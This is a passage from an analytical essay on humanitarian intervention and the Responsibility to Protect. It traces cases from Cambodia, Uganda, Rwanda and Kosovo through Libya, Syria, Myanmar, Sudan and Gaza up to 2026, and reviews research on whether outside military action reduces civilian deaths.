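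Ieng Thirith, who spoke for the Khmer Rouge after the vote, called it a "powerful instrument" in their struggle. The Assembly seated them again in 1980, by 74 votes to 35, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pol Pot's delegation seated again by UN* (1980). From 1982 they shared the seat with two non-communist groups, and this coalition held it for the rest of the decade. Vietnam kept troops in Cambodia until 1989 and fought Khmer Rouge guerrillas, who received Chinese aid through Thailand.

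### Uganda and Tanzania, 1979

Idi Amin, an army commander, seized power in Uganda in 1971. His soldiers killed members of ethnic groups they distrusted, above all the Acholi and Langi, along with politicians, judges and anyone else they suspected of opposing him. The International Commission of Jurists estimated that he had killed at least 80,000 people and more probably about 300,000. Exile groups put the number at 500,000. Exiles and human rights organisations had publicised the murders for years, but the Organisation of African Unity held its 1975 summit in Kampala and made Amin its chairman.

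In late 1978 Amin's army invaded north-western Tanzania, and he announced that he had annexed part of it. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, declared war in November after the OAU failed to settle the dispute, according to the Daily Monitor's *How battle of Lukaya shaped war between Uganda, Tanzania*. His army expelled the invaders and advanced into Uganda. Libya sent troops to help Amin, but the Tanzanians and their Ugandan allies defeated them at Lukaya in March 1979 and took Kampala on 11 April.

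Nyerere justified the invasion mainly as self-defence. He described two separate wars, Tanzania's against an aggressor and the Ugandans' own against a dictator, although Tanzanian soldiers did most of the fighting in both. The EastAfrican's *Dar's Amin ouster* recalls that Tanzania hurriedly assembled a front of exiled dissidents so that Ugandans would not see its army as a purely foreign invader. *The Ugandan–Tanzanian War*, a legal study, concludes that Tanzania's justifications were vague and that its invasion went far beyond self-defence. *Abnormal*, an article in a student journal, argues that Nyerere also had humanitarian reasons but would not admit to them because the OAU's rules did not allow for them. If so, the rules affected his public justification more than his actions.

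Sudan and Nigeria complained at the next OAU summit, but most African governments quietly welcomed Amin's fall. Foreign governments soon dealt with his successors as the government of Uganda. The reaction to Vietnam, which had overthrown a far deadlier regime in Cambodia three months earlier, was much harsher. *The Ugandan–Tanzanian War* attributes the leniency toward Tanzania to political convenience, since Amin had become a nuisance to almost everyone. He also had no great power behind him, and Tanzania was not advancing a superpower's interests.

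For many Ugandans, the invasion did not bring safety. The EastAfrican reports that during the war attackers slaughtered Ugandan Nubians, a community from which Amin had drawn many supporters, and destroyed their neighbourhoods. Milton Obote, the president Amin had overthrown, returned to power after a disputed election in 1980. His army then killed civilians in a war against rebels, and some estimates of the dead match or exceed those for Amin's rule.

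### Rwanda, 1994

In August 1993 Rwanda's government, controlled by politicians from the Hutu majority, signed a peace agreement with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army led mainly by exiled Tutsis. Hutu extremists opposed the agreement's power-sharing terms. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana, and for the next hundred days soldiers, militias and many civilians murdered Tutsis and moderate Hutus. An independent inquiry commissioned by the United Nations in 1999 estimated the death toll at about 800,000. Human Rights Watch has estimated at least 500,000, and Rwanda's government more than a million.

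UN peacekeepers were already in the country, at the request of both sides. Their commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, had led the planning team, which judged that the mission needed 4,500 troops. The United States suggested a symbolic presence of 100, and the Security Council eventually approved about 2,500. The planners had not seen a UN investigator's report, published that August, which discussed whether massacres of Tutsis might already amount to genocide.

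On 11 January 1994 Dallaire cabled UN headquarters about an informant in the Interahamwe, the militia of Habyarimana's party. The man had orders to register every Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said that his men could kill up to 1,000 people in twenty minutes and that they planned to murder Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw. He offered to reveal a store of weapons. Dallaire had some doubts about him but wanted to act within 36 hours.

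Headquarters forbade the operation because it exceeded the mission's mandate. It told Dallaire and the UN's senior envoy to take the information to Habyarimana and to assume that he knew nothing about the militia's activities. They did, and they also confronted the president of Habyarimana's party, who reportedly ordered his people to distribute the weapons faster. When Dallaire asked again in February to search for arms, headquarters answered that public security was the Rwandan authorities' responsibility. Respect for the government's authority over its own territory did real damage here, although the government had agreed to let the peacekeepers in. The UN also kept threatening to withdraw the peacekeepers, which the militia wanted, unless the parties formed a transitional government.

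The killers carried out much of the plan the informant had described. On 7 April Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium decided to withdraw its contingent and lobbied the Security Council to pull out the whole force. After Belgian troops left a school in Kigali where about 2,000 people had taken shelter, Rwandan soldiers and militiamen waiting outside massacred many of the people sheltering there. Belgium, France, Italy and the United States sent their own forces to evacuate foreigners.

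Nigeria proposed strengthening the UN mission in Rwanda. The United States at first would accept only a withdrawal, and Britain argued that Somalia, where peacekeepers had recently suffered heavy losses, had shown how quickly conditions could become dangerous. On 21 April the Security Council voted unanimously to cut the force to about 270. Members justified the cut mainly by saying there was no ceasefire for peacekeepers to monitor, which treated the massacres as a by-product of the war. Rwanda held one of the Council's elected seats, so the delegate of the government directing the genocide took part in the deliberations and later voted against an arms embargo on his own country.

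By the end of April the estimated death toll had reached 200,000, and the UN's Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, asked the Council to reconsider. The Council authorised a larger force of a planned 5,500 troops on 17 May, but the mission still had only 550 on 25 July.

France, which had long supported the Hutu-led government, offered to send its own troops, and the Council authorised the operation on 22 June by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. The French set up a protected zone in the south-west, but the RPF ended the genocide by winning the war in July. More than a million Rwandans fled to Zaire, where the militia infiltrated the refugee camps. Rwanda invaded Zaire in 1996 to break up the camps, and the war that followed brought down Mobutu.

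The UN inquiry into the Rwandan genocide blamed the failure to stop it on a lack of resources and will, and concluded that 2,500 soldiers should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres. Legal barriers explain little of the failure. The Security Council had the power to act, nobody cast a veto, and troops were in place when the killing began.

### Kosovo, 1999

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, which with Montenegro made up what remained of Yugoslavia. Most people in Kosovo were ethnic Albanians. Slobodan Milošević, then Serbia's leader, took away the province's autonomy in 1989, and by 1998 an Albanian guerrilla force, the Kosovo Liberation Army, was attacking police and officials. Serbian and Yugoslav forces retaliated against whole villages. The war is usually estimated to have killed about 10,000 people, most of them Albanians. The Humanitarian Law Center, a human rights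 group founded in Belgrade, has documented about 13,500 dead and missing between 1998 and 2000, including fighters on both sides. Most of the killing took place after NATO, the Western military alliance, began bombing in March 1999, and more than 800,000 Albanians fled or were expelled in the same period.

International monitors were in Kosovo from late 1998, and in January 1999 they found the bodies of about 45 Albanians in the village of Račak. The Security Council had already declared the situation in Kosovo a threat to peace in the region and demanded a ceasefire, but it had not authorised force. Russia made clear that it would veto any resolution that did so, and China was also opposed. After Yugoslavia rejected a settlement that would have brought a NATO-led force into Kosovo, NATO bombed the country for 78 days without asking the Council to vote.

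No member of NATO had been attacked, so the alliance could hardly claim self-defence as India, Vietnam and Tanzania had. Britain argued that states could use force as an exceptional measure to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. Other members pointed to the Council's earlier resolutions and the urgency of the crisis, and most avoided claiming a general right. NATO's members also had their own interests. They feared more refugees and a wider Balkan war, and they did not want to be seen backing down from their threats.

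Yugoslavia's government said it was fighting terrorists on its own territory and that NATO had committed aggression. It also objected that the proposed settlement would have let NATO troops move freely through all of Yugoslavia, not only Kosovo. It sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, which found that it had no jurisdiction and never ruled on whether the bombing was lawful. The bombing killed about 500 civilians according to Human Rights Watch, and at least 1,200 according to the Yugoslav government.

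Russia's delegate argued that only the Security Council could authorise force, and that by bypassing the Council NATO was undermining the whole Charter system, whatever abuses it claimed to be preventing. In March 1999 Russia put a resolution condemning NATO's bombing campaign to the Council, which rejected it by twelve votes to three. The vote spared NATO a condemnation but did not authorise the campaign. China called Kosovo an internal matter for Yugoslavia and rejected interference under any pretext. Its anger grew in May, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, which the United States said was a mistake.

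In 2000, an independent commission set up on the initiative of Sweden's prime minister called NATO's intervention in Kosovo "illegal but legitimate", according to a summary of its report on the website Balkan Witness. The intervention was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, but the commission considered it legitimate because diplomacy had run out and the intervention freed most of Kosovo's people from Serbian oppression. The commission blamed Russia's rigid commitment to a veto for forcing NATO to act without a mandate. It also found that NATO's own threats of force had violated the UN Charter and were hard to reconcile with a peaceful settlement.

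The verdict describes the problem honestly, but it doesn't answer the Russian objection, because any government planning an invasion could call its own cause legitimate. In 2014, Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo to defend Russia's annexation of Crimea, where there had been no comparable atrocity.

Milošević gave way in June 1999. The Security Council placed Kosovo under UN administration while reaffirming Yugoslavia's sovereignty over it. Many Serbs and Roma fled Albanian reprisals. RFE/RL reported that the commission considered a referendum on independence legitimate but full independence impossible, because Kosovo could not defend itself. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and Serbia, Russia and China still do not recognise it.

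### Why some victims got help

All the interveners had reasons to fight besides the suffering of the victims. The rescues still mattered to people such as the Cambodians who survived because Vietnam wanted a secure border. But these motives affect who gets rescued, and the rule of non-intervention gives a murderous ruler the most protection when he avoids threatening anyone strong. Pol Pot and Amin both attacked a neighbour that was able to overthrow them, and either might have lasted much longer if he had confined his violence to his own people.

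Neighbours acted more readily than distant powers because they suffered more if they did nothing. India had to feed millions of refugees, while the United States could treat the massacre they had fled as an obstacle to its diplomacy with China. Neighbours could also send an army overland. But some neighbours helped perpetrators. Thailand let aid through to the Khmer Rouge, and Zaire sheltered the organisers of Rwanda's genocide. NATO was a partial exception because the United States, which led the bombing, was far away, though several of its European allies were close.

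Ignorance excuses very little of other governments' inaction in East Pakistan or Rwanda. Warnings are often less clear at the time than they look afterwards. In early March 1994 Dallaire, the UN force commander in Rwanda, discounted suggestions that recent killings in Kigali had an ethnic motive. That uncertainty might excuse caution in January or February, but it cannot explain why the Security Council voted to cut the force on 21 April, two weeks into the slaughter, or why governments failed to supply new troops for two months after authorising them.

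Kofi Annan, who had headed the UN's peacekeeping department when it turned down Dallaire's request, was Secretary-General by the time of the Kosovo war. In 2000 he asked governments how they should respond to another Rwanda if they regarded humanitarian intervention as an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. Canada set up a commission to find an answer, and the commission reported in 2001.

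## What did the Responsibility to Protect change?

Canada's International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, led by Gareth Evans of Australia and Mohamed Sahnoun of Algeria, consulted more than 200 people in cities from Beijing to Maputo. Its report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), replaced the question of whether outsiders have a right to intervene with the question of who has a duty to protect people in danger. Under the report, that duty falls first on the state. If the state is "unwilling or unable" to stop serious harm to its people, the duty passes to other states, and the rule of non-intervention gives way.

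The commissioners described this as a shift from sovereignty as control to sovereignty as responsibility. The UN's page *About the Responsibility to Protect* traces the idea to Francis Deng, a Sudanese diplomat. The commissioners insisted that the shift took nothing away from states, because a state accepts duties when it signs the UN Charter. That seems to understate the change, since a right that lapses when its holder fails a test is weaker than one that doesn't. They proposed a form of conditional sovereignty, in which a ruler's authority depends on meeting minimum standards for how people are treated.

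### The tests for using force

The commissioners set six tests for military intervention. The cause must be just, meaning that large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing is under way or imminent. The interveners' main purpose must be to stop the suffering. They must have reasonable grounds for thinking that milder measures would fail, and they must use no more force than protection requires. They need a reasonable chance of succeeding without making matters worse than inaction would. Finally, the right authority must approve.

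Just cause included deaths from neglect, the collapse of a state, or a natural disaster that a government could not or would not deal with, as well as murder by governments. The commission excluded abuses that fell short of killing or ethnic cleansing, such as systematic racial discrimination and the imprisonment of political opponents, and suggested sanctions for those. By this standard, invading a country to stop its ruler from enslaving a people would not be justified unless the ruler also killed or expelled many of them.

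The commissioners wanted the Security Council to decide whether to intervene. They asked its permanent members not to veto an intervention that had majority support unless their own vital interests were at stake. If the Council refused or delayed, the General Assembly could consider the matter in an emergency session, or a regional organisation could act within its own area and seek the Council's approval afterwards. They warned the Council that if it failed to act in a shocking case, other states might act without it. They left open whether such action would be lawful, which was the question Kosovo had raised.

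### What governments accepted in 2005

The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 made many governments more suspicious of anyone who proposed to rescue people by force. World leaders still endorsed the Responsibility to Protect (R2P) at a UN summit in September 2005, but the text they adopted, in paragraphs 138 and 139 of the summit's outcome document, is much more cautious than the commission's proposals.

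| | Commission, 2001 | Summit, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, whatever the cause | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity |
| When others may use force | The state is unwilling or unable to stop the harm | Peaceful means are inadequate and the authorities "manifestly fail" to protect people |
| Tests for force | Six | None: governments decide "case by case" |
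| Who authorises force | The Security Council, with fallbacks if it fails | The Security Council |
| Veto | Permanent members should hold back | No mention |
| After an intervention | A duty to help rebuild | No specific duty |

The new trigger left out natural disasters. It was wider in one respect, because crimes against humanity include enslavement.

The leaders accepted a responsibility to use diplomacy and other peaceful means to protect people in other countries. They promised less on force, saying only that they were "prepared to take collective action" through the Council. John Bolton, the American ambassador to the UN, had told other delegations before the summit that the United States would not accept any legal obligation to intervene. The Council could already authorise force, so the summit gave nobody a new power. But the text made it harder for governments that had endorsed it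 to excuse inaction by calling a massacre abroad purely the business of the state committing it, as American officials had done in 1971.

In 2009 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon arranged these commitments into three "pillars". Under the first, each state protects its own population from the four crimes. Under the second, other states help it do so, for example by training police or mediating disputes. Under the third, other states respond in a "timely and decisive" way when a state manifestly fails. The third pillar includes sanctions, investigations and diplomacy as well as force, but governments have argued mainly about force ever since.

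African governments had already gone further on paper in 2000, when they gave the African Union, which replaced the Organisation of African Unity, a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Union has never used this right against a government's wishes. In December 2015 its security council proposed sending 5,000 troops to Burundi. Burundi's government threatened to fight them, and African leaders dropped the plan the next month.

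### Libya, 2011

Protests against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, began in the eastern city of Benghazi in mid-February 2011. Security forces shot demonstrators, and the protests turned into an armed rebellion. On 22 February Gaddafi called his opponents rats on television and promised to hunt them down house by house. Four days later, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1970. It imposed an arms embargo, froze the assets of Gaddafi and members of his family, and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for atrocity crimes.

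By the middle of March Gaddafi's army was approaching Benghazi, which had about 700,000 inhabitants, and the Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone. On 17 March the Council passed Resolution 1973, which authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, including South Africa, Nigeria and Gabon. Brazil, Germany and India abstained, as did China and Russia, either of which could have vetoed the resolution. China's delegate said his government had serious difficulty with parts of it but attached great importance to the views of Arab and African states.

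French aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces outside Benghazi two days later and stopped their advance. At the end of March NATO took command of the whole operation. President Obama said on 28 March that broadening the military mission to include regime change would be a mistake. In mid-April Obama, British prime minister David Cameron and French president Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO should continue its operations as long as he held power.

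In practice, NATO and its partners helped the rebels win. France parachuted weapons to them, and Qatar sent arms and soldiers. Gaddafi said he accepted an African Union proposal for a ceasefire and negotiations, but the rebels rejected it because it did not require him to leave. Tripoli fell in August. On 20 October, NATO aircraft struck Gaddafi's convoy as he tried to escape from Sirte, and rebels captured and killed him.

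NATO's defenders argue that no civilian was safe while Gaddafi commanded an army. He had announced ceasefires and broken them, and his forces besieged and shelled the city of Misrata for weeks. The commission's tests don't settle whether NATO went too far. The commissioners wrote that overthrowing a regime "is not, as such, a legitimate objective", but that disabling its capacity to harm its own people might be essential. NATO could claim to have done the second. But it's hard to see why protecting civilians required air support for rebels advancing on towns that supported Gaddafi, or why governments concerned only with civilians would have shown so little interest in a ceasefire.

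In September 2016 the cross-party Foreign Affairs Committee of Britain's House of Commons reported on the war in Libya. It found that the intervention had secured Benghazi within 24 hours but by the summer of 2011 had drifted into "an opportunist policy of regime change", with no strategy for what would follow. Libya broke up among rival militias, and weapons from Gaddafi's stores spread across the region. The committee held Cameron ultimately responsible for failing to develop a coherent strategy.

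The members also concluded that the available evidence did not support the claim that Gaddafi would have ordered a massacre of civilians in Benghazi. He had threatened to show no mercy, but had also offered to spare rebels who laid down their weapons. When his troops retook the town of Ajdabiya in March, they did not massacre its people. Alan Kuperman, an American political scientist, had made a similar argument using hospital figures from Misrata. Of 949 people wounded there in the first seven weeks, only 30 were women or children, which suggested to him that Gaddafi's forces were aiming at fighters.

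The hospital figures show that Gaddafi's forces were not firing at random into crowds of families, but the wounded men may not all have been fighters. A massacre can also target men, as at Srebrenica in Bosnia in 1995, where the killers chose mainly men and boys. Gaddafi's record gave the people of Benghazi good reason to be afraid. Human Rights Watch estimates that his guards killed about 1,200 inmates at Tripoli's Abu Salim prison in 1996, and a UN inquiry found in 2012 that his forces had committed crimes against humanity during the uprising. The British government rejected the committee's conclusion and maintained that he had been about to carry out his threats.

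Some estimates of the likely deaths were extravagant. One of Obama's advisers reportedly spoke of up to 100,000, for which there was little evidence. A massacre of hundreds or a few thousand seems much more plausible, but nobody can establish what would have happened. Every preventive rescue has this problem. The commissioners wanted to allow action before the killing began because waiting for it would be indefensible, but acting early enough removes the best evidence that action was needed.

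### Vetoes on Syria

In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's security forces began shooting protesters in March 2011, while NATO was bombing Libya. On 4 October Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution that condemned the repression and raised the possibility of sanctions. Russia's ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria apart from the Libyan experience. Brazil, India and South Africa, which had complaints about the intervention in Libya, abstained. Russia and China vetoed two more resolutions in 2012, and in 2014 they blocked a proposal to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court, which the other thirteen members supported. The UN's human rights office estimated that the war killed more than 306,000 civilians in its first ten years.

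Libya gave Russia a respectable reason for its vetoes, but Russia had others. Assad was an old ally who let the Russian navy use the port of Tartus. None of the three resolutions that Russia and China vetoed in 2011 and 2012 authorised force, so the danger of another Libya was at most indirect. India and South Africa, whose governments were as angry about Libya as Russia's, voted for the resolution that Russia and China vetoed in February 2012. So Libya probably lost R2P the support of some undecided governments without changing Russia's mind about Assad. In 2015 Russia sent its air force to fight for him, which it considered lawful because he had invited it.

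In November 2011 Brazil tried to repair the damage by proposing "responsibility while protecting", under which states would use force only after exhausting peaceful means and the Council would monitor how they carried out its mandates. This brought back much of what governments had dropped in 2005. Western governments worried that a strict sequence of steps would delay urgent action, and Brazil soon stopped promoting the idea. The Chinese scholar Ruan Zongze suggested a stricter version called "responsible protection". He wanted interveners to protect the population rather than a particular political party or armed group, and to take responsibility for rebuilding afterwards.

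### Myanmar and the Rohingya

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. The Security Council expressed concern but took no coercive measures against Myanmar, which China protected. In 2019 The Gambia, a small West African country, took Myanmar to the International Court of Justice, accusing it of breaching the Genocide Convention. In January 2020 the court unanimously ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya while the case proceeded (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, 2026).

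On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. The court had never before found a state responsible for committing that crime, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). An unofficial guide, *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, gives the main findings. The judges accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead and found that the attackers had wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages. Myanmar said it had been fighting an armed group that had attacked police and army posts. The majority accepted that those attacks had happened, but found many features of Myanmar's operations inconsistent with counter-insurgency.

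The six dissenting judges did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but they disagreed with the majority about intent. They thought the army might have wanted to drive the Rohingya out or punish them collectively, so an intention to destroy them was not the only reasonable explanation. The majority also rejected parts of The Gambia's case. It did not find conclusive proof that Myanmar had imposed measures to prevent births among the Rohingya, and the judges voted fourteen to one to reject a claim of direct and public incitement.

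The court ordered Myanmar to investigate suspects, change its laws and let displaced Rohingya return safely. Myanmar must return or replace their property, or pay compensation where that is not enough, and it has two years to report on this. Myanmar cannot appeal, as Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains. Its government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). If Myanmar disobeys, The Gambia can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but China or any other permanent member can veto enforcement.

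R2P had at most an indirect part in this result. The Gambia sued under a 1948 treaty. But the table of contents of the ruling, which the International Court of Justice published as *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2026), lists long sections on reports by two investigative bodies set up by the UN Human Rights Council, an elected body of 47 states with no veto. Other UN bodies could still collect evidence when the Security Council would not act, and in this case the court used that evidence.

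### Sudan and Gaza

Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, once its partner in government, went to war in April 2023. In June 2024 the Security Council demanded that the Rapid Support Forces end their siege of El Fasher, but they continued it. That November Britain and Sierra Leone proposed a resolution calling for a ceasefire and steps to protect civilians. Fourteen members supported it, but Russia vetoed it. Russia's delegate objected that protecting civilians in Sudan was the Sudanese government's responsibility, and so used the first pillar of R2P to argue against the third. El Fasher fell in October 2025, and the massacre there followed.

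The United States government had concluded in January 2025 that the Rapid Support Forces were committing genocide, but it neither sent troops nor asked the Council to authorise any. Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates at the International Court of Justice in 2025, accusing them of arming the group, which the Emirates deny. The court dismissed the case because the Emirates had not accepted its jurisdiction over disputes about genocide. In July 2026 Germany's delegate told the General Assembly that another Sudanese city, El Obeid, was under continuous attack and at risk of large-scale atrocities.

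In Gaza the perpetrators and the people in danger do not belong to the same state. Hamas, which governed the territory, led an attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed about 1,200 people. Israel's response had killed more than 70,000 Palestinians by the end of 2025, according to Gaza's health ministry, whose count does not separate civilians from fighters. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, its former defence minister and a Hamas commander on charges of war crimes and crimes against humanity. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide. Israel rejects the charge and says it acted in self-defence.

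South Africa has sued Israel under the Genocide Convention. The International Court of Justice ordered interim measures in 2024, before considering whether genocide had taken place. *UN's top court opens Myanmar Rohingya genocide case* (Arab News, 2026), published before the Myanmar judgment, reported that people expected the Myanmar case to affect the one against Israel. The judges' dispute over how to infer intent could matter a great deal in the Israel case.

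Between October 2023 and September 2025 the United States vetoed six draft resolutions calling for a ceasefire or humanitarian pauses in Gaza. Sovereignty explains little of this, since few governments recognise any Israeli sovereignty over Gaza. The United States protected Israel on the Council, much as Russia protected Syria and China protected Myanmar. Many governments had heard American officials condemn the vetoes on Syria before they saw the United States use its own veto over Gaza.

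### R2P in 2026

The General Assembly held its annual debate on R2P on 6 July 2026. Fifty states and two regional organisations spoke on behalf of 89 countries, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026). The previous year, 58 states and the European Union spoke for 99 countries. Most speakers still supported R2P. Twenty speakers, representing 68 states, raised the situation in Gaza and the occupied Palestinian territory amid complaints of double standards. The Centre, which campaigns for R2P, also reported that very few speakers named particular countries, unlike in earlier debates.

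Secretary-General António Guterres called R2P an "unfulfilled promise" in 2025, according to Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025). His report for the United Nations, *Sustained implementation of the responsibility to protect* (2026), is mostly about prevention. It lists five lessons from two decades, including that protection "begins at home", with other states in a supporting role, and that states should avoid double standards. None of the lessons is about military force. The report also counts more than 204 million people living under the full or contested control of armed groups or beyond the reach of state services. A doctrine that starts with the duties of governments may offer them little.

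Supporters have put much of their effort into restraining the veto. France and Mexico want the permanent members to promise not to use it in cases of mass atrocity, and 118 states back the proposal, according to the United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly*. Mexico's delegate, speaking also for France, still had to appeal to the permanent members to join. They have the least reason to agree because they would give up the most. A smaller reform has succeeded, and since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate every veto, so a government that blocks action can expect public complaints.

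Several governments rejected R2P outright. In the UN's transcript of the morning session, Cuba's delegate asked who decides when to apply it, and accused unnamed states of using sanctions to create humanitarian crises as pretexts for intervention. North Korea's delegate argued that protecting a population is solely the responsibility of its own state. Governments that accept the principle also complained. Pakistan's delegate said that states once eager to act even without the Council's approval were now unwilling to meet the collective responsibility they had agreed to in 2005. Pakistan Today's *Pakistan Urges UN to Apply R2P Without Selectivity* (2026) notes that he named no territory, though his government regularly criticises Israel's occupation of Palestinian land and India's presence in Kashmir.

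Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America disagree with one another about intervention as much as they disagree with Western governments. Rwanda's delegate complained that officials recognise the warning signs and then fail to act. Nigeria's delegate sided with the doctrine's supporters, but argued that others may invoke it only when a crisis spreads beyond a country's borders. That would exclude a ruler who kills only his own people, the case the commissioners most wanted to cover. Myanmar's delegate, who represents the government the army overthrew in 2021, asked for more coercion, including a halt to arms and jet fuel supplies to the army.

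China did not speak in the debate. It accepted R2P in 2005 and has never formally reversed that, but it reads the text narrowly. In 2009 its delegate told the General Assembly that R2P was a concept, not a rule of international law, and that no state should use it to put pressure on others. China accepts that states have a duty to protect their own people, and it prefers outside help to have the government's consent. It also insists that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, may authorise force.

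Those who fear pretexts can point to Russia. Its foreign minister invoked the responsibility to protect when Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, and Vladimir Putin claimed to be stopping a genocide in eastern Ukraine when Russia invaded that country in 2022. Three weeks into the 2022 invasion, the International Court of Justice said that it had seen no evidence of genocide and ordered Russia to suspend its operations, but Russia ignored the order.

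American leaders used some humanitarian arguments in 2026 without relying on R2P. When American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Washington presented the raid mainly as law enforcement against an indicted drug trafficker. Iran's security forces were killing protesters that month, and Donald Trump said the United States would come to the protesters' rescue. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, he mentioned those killings and urged Iranians to take over their government, but gave Iran's missiles and nuclear programme as the main reasons for the war. The United States did not seek the Council's authorisation first.

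### Changed expectations or a hollow norm?

Alex Bellamy, an Australian political scientist, is the best-known academic defender of R2P. He argues that it has changed what governments expect of one another, so that they now mostly debate how to respond to a massacre inside another state rather than whether it concerns them. He points out that Libya was the first case in which the Council authorised force to protect people against the wishes of a functioning government. The Council kept using the idea after Libya, mentioning R2P in dozens of resolutions since 2011, compared with only a handful before. On this view, R2P can be a norm even though states sometimes break it.

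Aidan Hehir, a political scientist in Britain who wrote *Hollow Norms and the Responsibility to Protect* (2019), thinks governments support R2P because it requires so little of them. They can affirm it every year, appoint an official to coordinate prevention and carry on as before. The Council still acts only when its permanent members' interests allow, as it did before 2005. Hehir regards widespread approval as a bad sign, because abusive governments would be unlikely to endorse a rule that threatened them.

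What governments say has changed. In 1979 West Germany and Italy condemned the Khmer Rouge and still voted to seat their delegation. In 2026 only a few delegates defended non-intervention as a principle that overrides everything else. But Bellamy needs cases in which R2P changed what governments did, and these are harder to find. Libya is the obvious candidate, since the Security Council authorised force barely a month after the first protests. Yet Gaddafi had quarrelled with most Arab rulers and, like Idi Amin, had no great power behind him. In Syria, Myanmar, Sudan and Gaza, where at least one permanent member objected to strong measures, R2P did not overcome the objection.

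Hehir's argument is therefore stronger on the use of force. Bellamy's case is stronger for investigations and public pressure, which don't need the permanent members' consent, although the Rohingya waited nine years for a judgment and may wait much longer to go home. Hehir has proposed a judicial body to decide when states must intervene if the Council is deadlocked, with a standing UN force to carry out its decisions. Creating them would probably require an amendment to the Charter, which every permanent member would have to ratify.

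## Does outside action save lives?

A court that could order interventions, as Hehir proposes, would be worth having only if those interventions saved more people than they killed. As with Benghazi, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise, so researchers compare places where outsiders acted with similar places where they did not. These comparisons can mislead because outsiders choose where to act.

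That choice can bias the comparison in either direction. If troops go where the killing is worst, they may look useless or even harmful, just as hospitals look dangerous if you only compare death rates inside and outside them. If troops avoid the worst places, they may look more useful than they are. *In Search of Lost Peace* (2025), by the economist Jing-Rong Zeng, found signs of both in UN deployments across Africa. Peacekeepers tended to go where conflict was becoming more likely but to avoid areas of extreme violence.

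Intervention can also distort the death counts. According to *Assessing the Anti-Atrocity Toolbox*, by Conley-Zilkic, Brechenmacher and Sarkar, these counts come mostly from media reports and human rights investigations. Foreign troops often bring journalists and investigators with them, so recorded deaths could rise even if actual deaths fell.

### Fighting the killers, or backing their enemies

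In 2005 the American political scientist Matthew Krain published a study of whether foreign military intervention reduced the severity of the genocides and politicides under way between 1955 and 1997. Only interventions that directly challenged the perpetrators or helped their targets made the killing less severe, while impartial ones had no clear effect. Even a single country or organisation acting against the perpetrators measurably reduced the severity, and such interventions did not generally make matters worse for the victims, according to ScienceBlog's *Direct military interventions can slow or stop genocide*.

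The period Krain studied includes the invasions of East Pakistan, Cambodia and Uganda, in which the interveners defeated the killers outright. An outside power that sends a few aircraft, or too few soldiers to win, can't count on the same result.

*Armed intervention and civilian victimization in intrastate conflicts* (Wood, Kathman and Gent, 2012), a study of civil wars between 1989 and 2005, gives more reason for caution. It argues that a side treats civilians worse when it is losing. The losing side needs more food, money and recruits just as it loses the territory that supplied them. It also loses the police and informers who kept people from helping the enemy, so it relies more on terror. As expected, the study found that the side outsiders supported killed fewer civilians and the side they opposed killed more. Helping rebels therefore tends to make the government kill more civilians,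 at least while it can still fight.

Slate's *Military Interventions Increase Civilian Deaths* (2013) drew on research by Wood and colleagues to argue that intervention typically fails to reduce civilian deaths. That goes too far, because they were explaining how many civilians each side kills. The total death toll could rise or fall, depending on which side was doing most of the killing and how quickly the war ended.

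The different samples may explain part of the disagreement with Krain. The governments he studied were already trying to destroy a group, and some could hardly have killed faster. Many governments in ordinary civil wars are holding back and can become far more violent. But timing matters even in genocides. In *Managing Threat, Cost, and Incentive to Kill*, Kathman and Wood (2011) studied cases from 1955 to 2005 and argued that killers speed up when outsiders first arrive, because the outsiders have not yet shown that they are willing to stay and fight. They found that impartial interventions offered the best chance of reducing the violence in the long run, whereas Krain had found them ineffective. Both studies rest on a few dozen episodes, only some of which drew any foreign troops, so neither can settle the matter.

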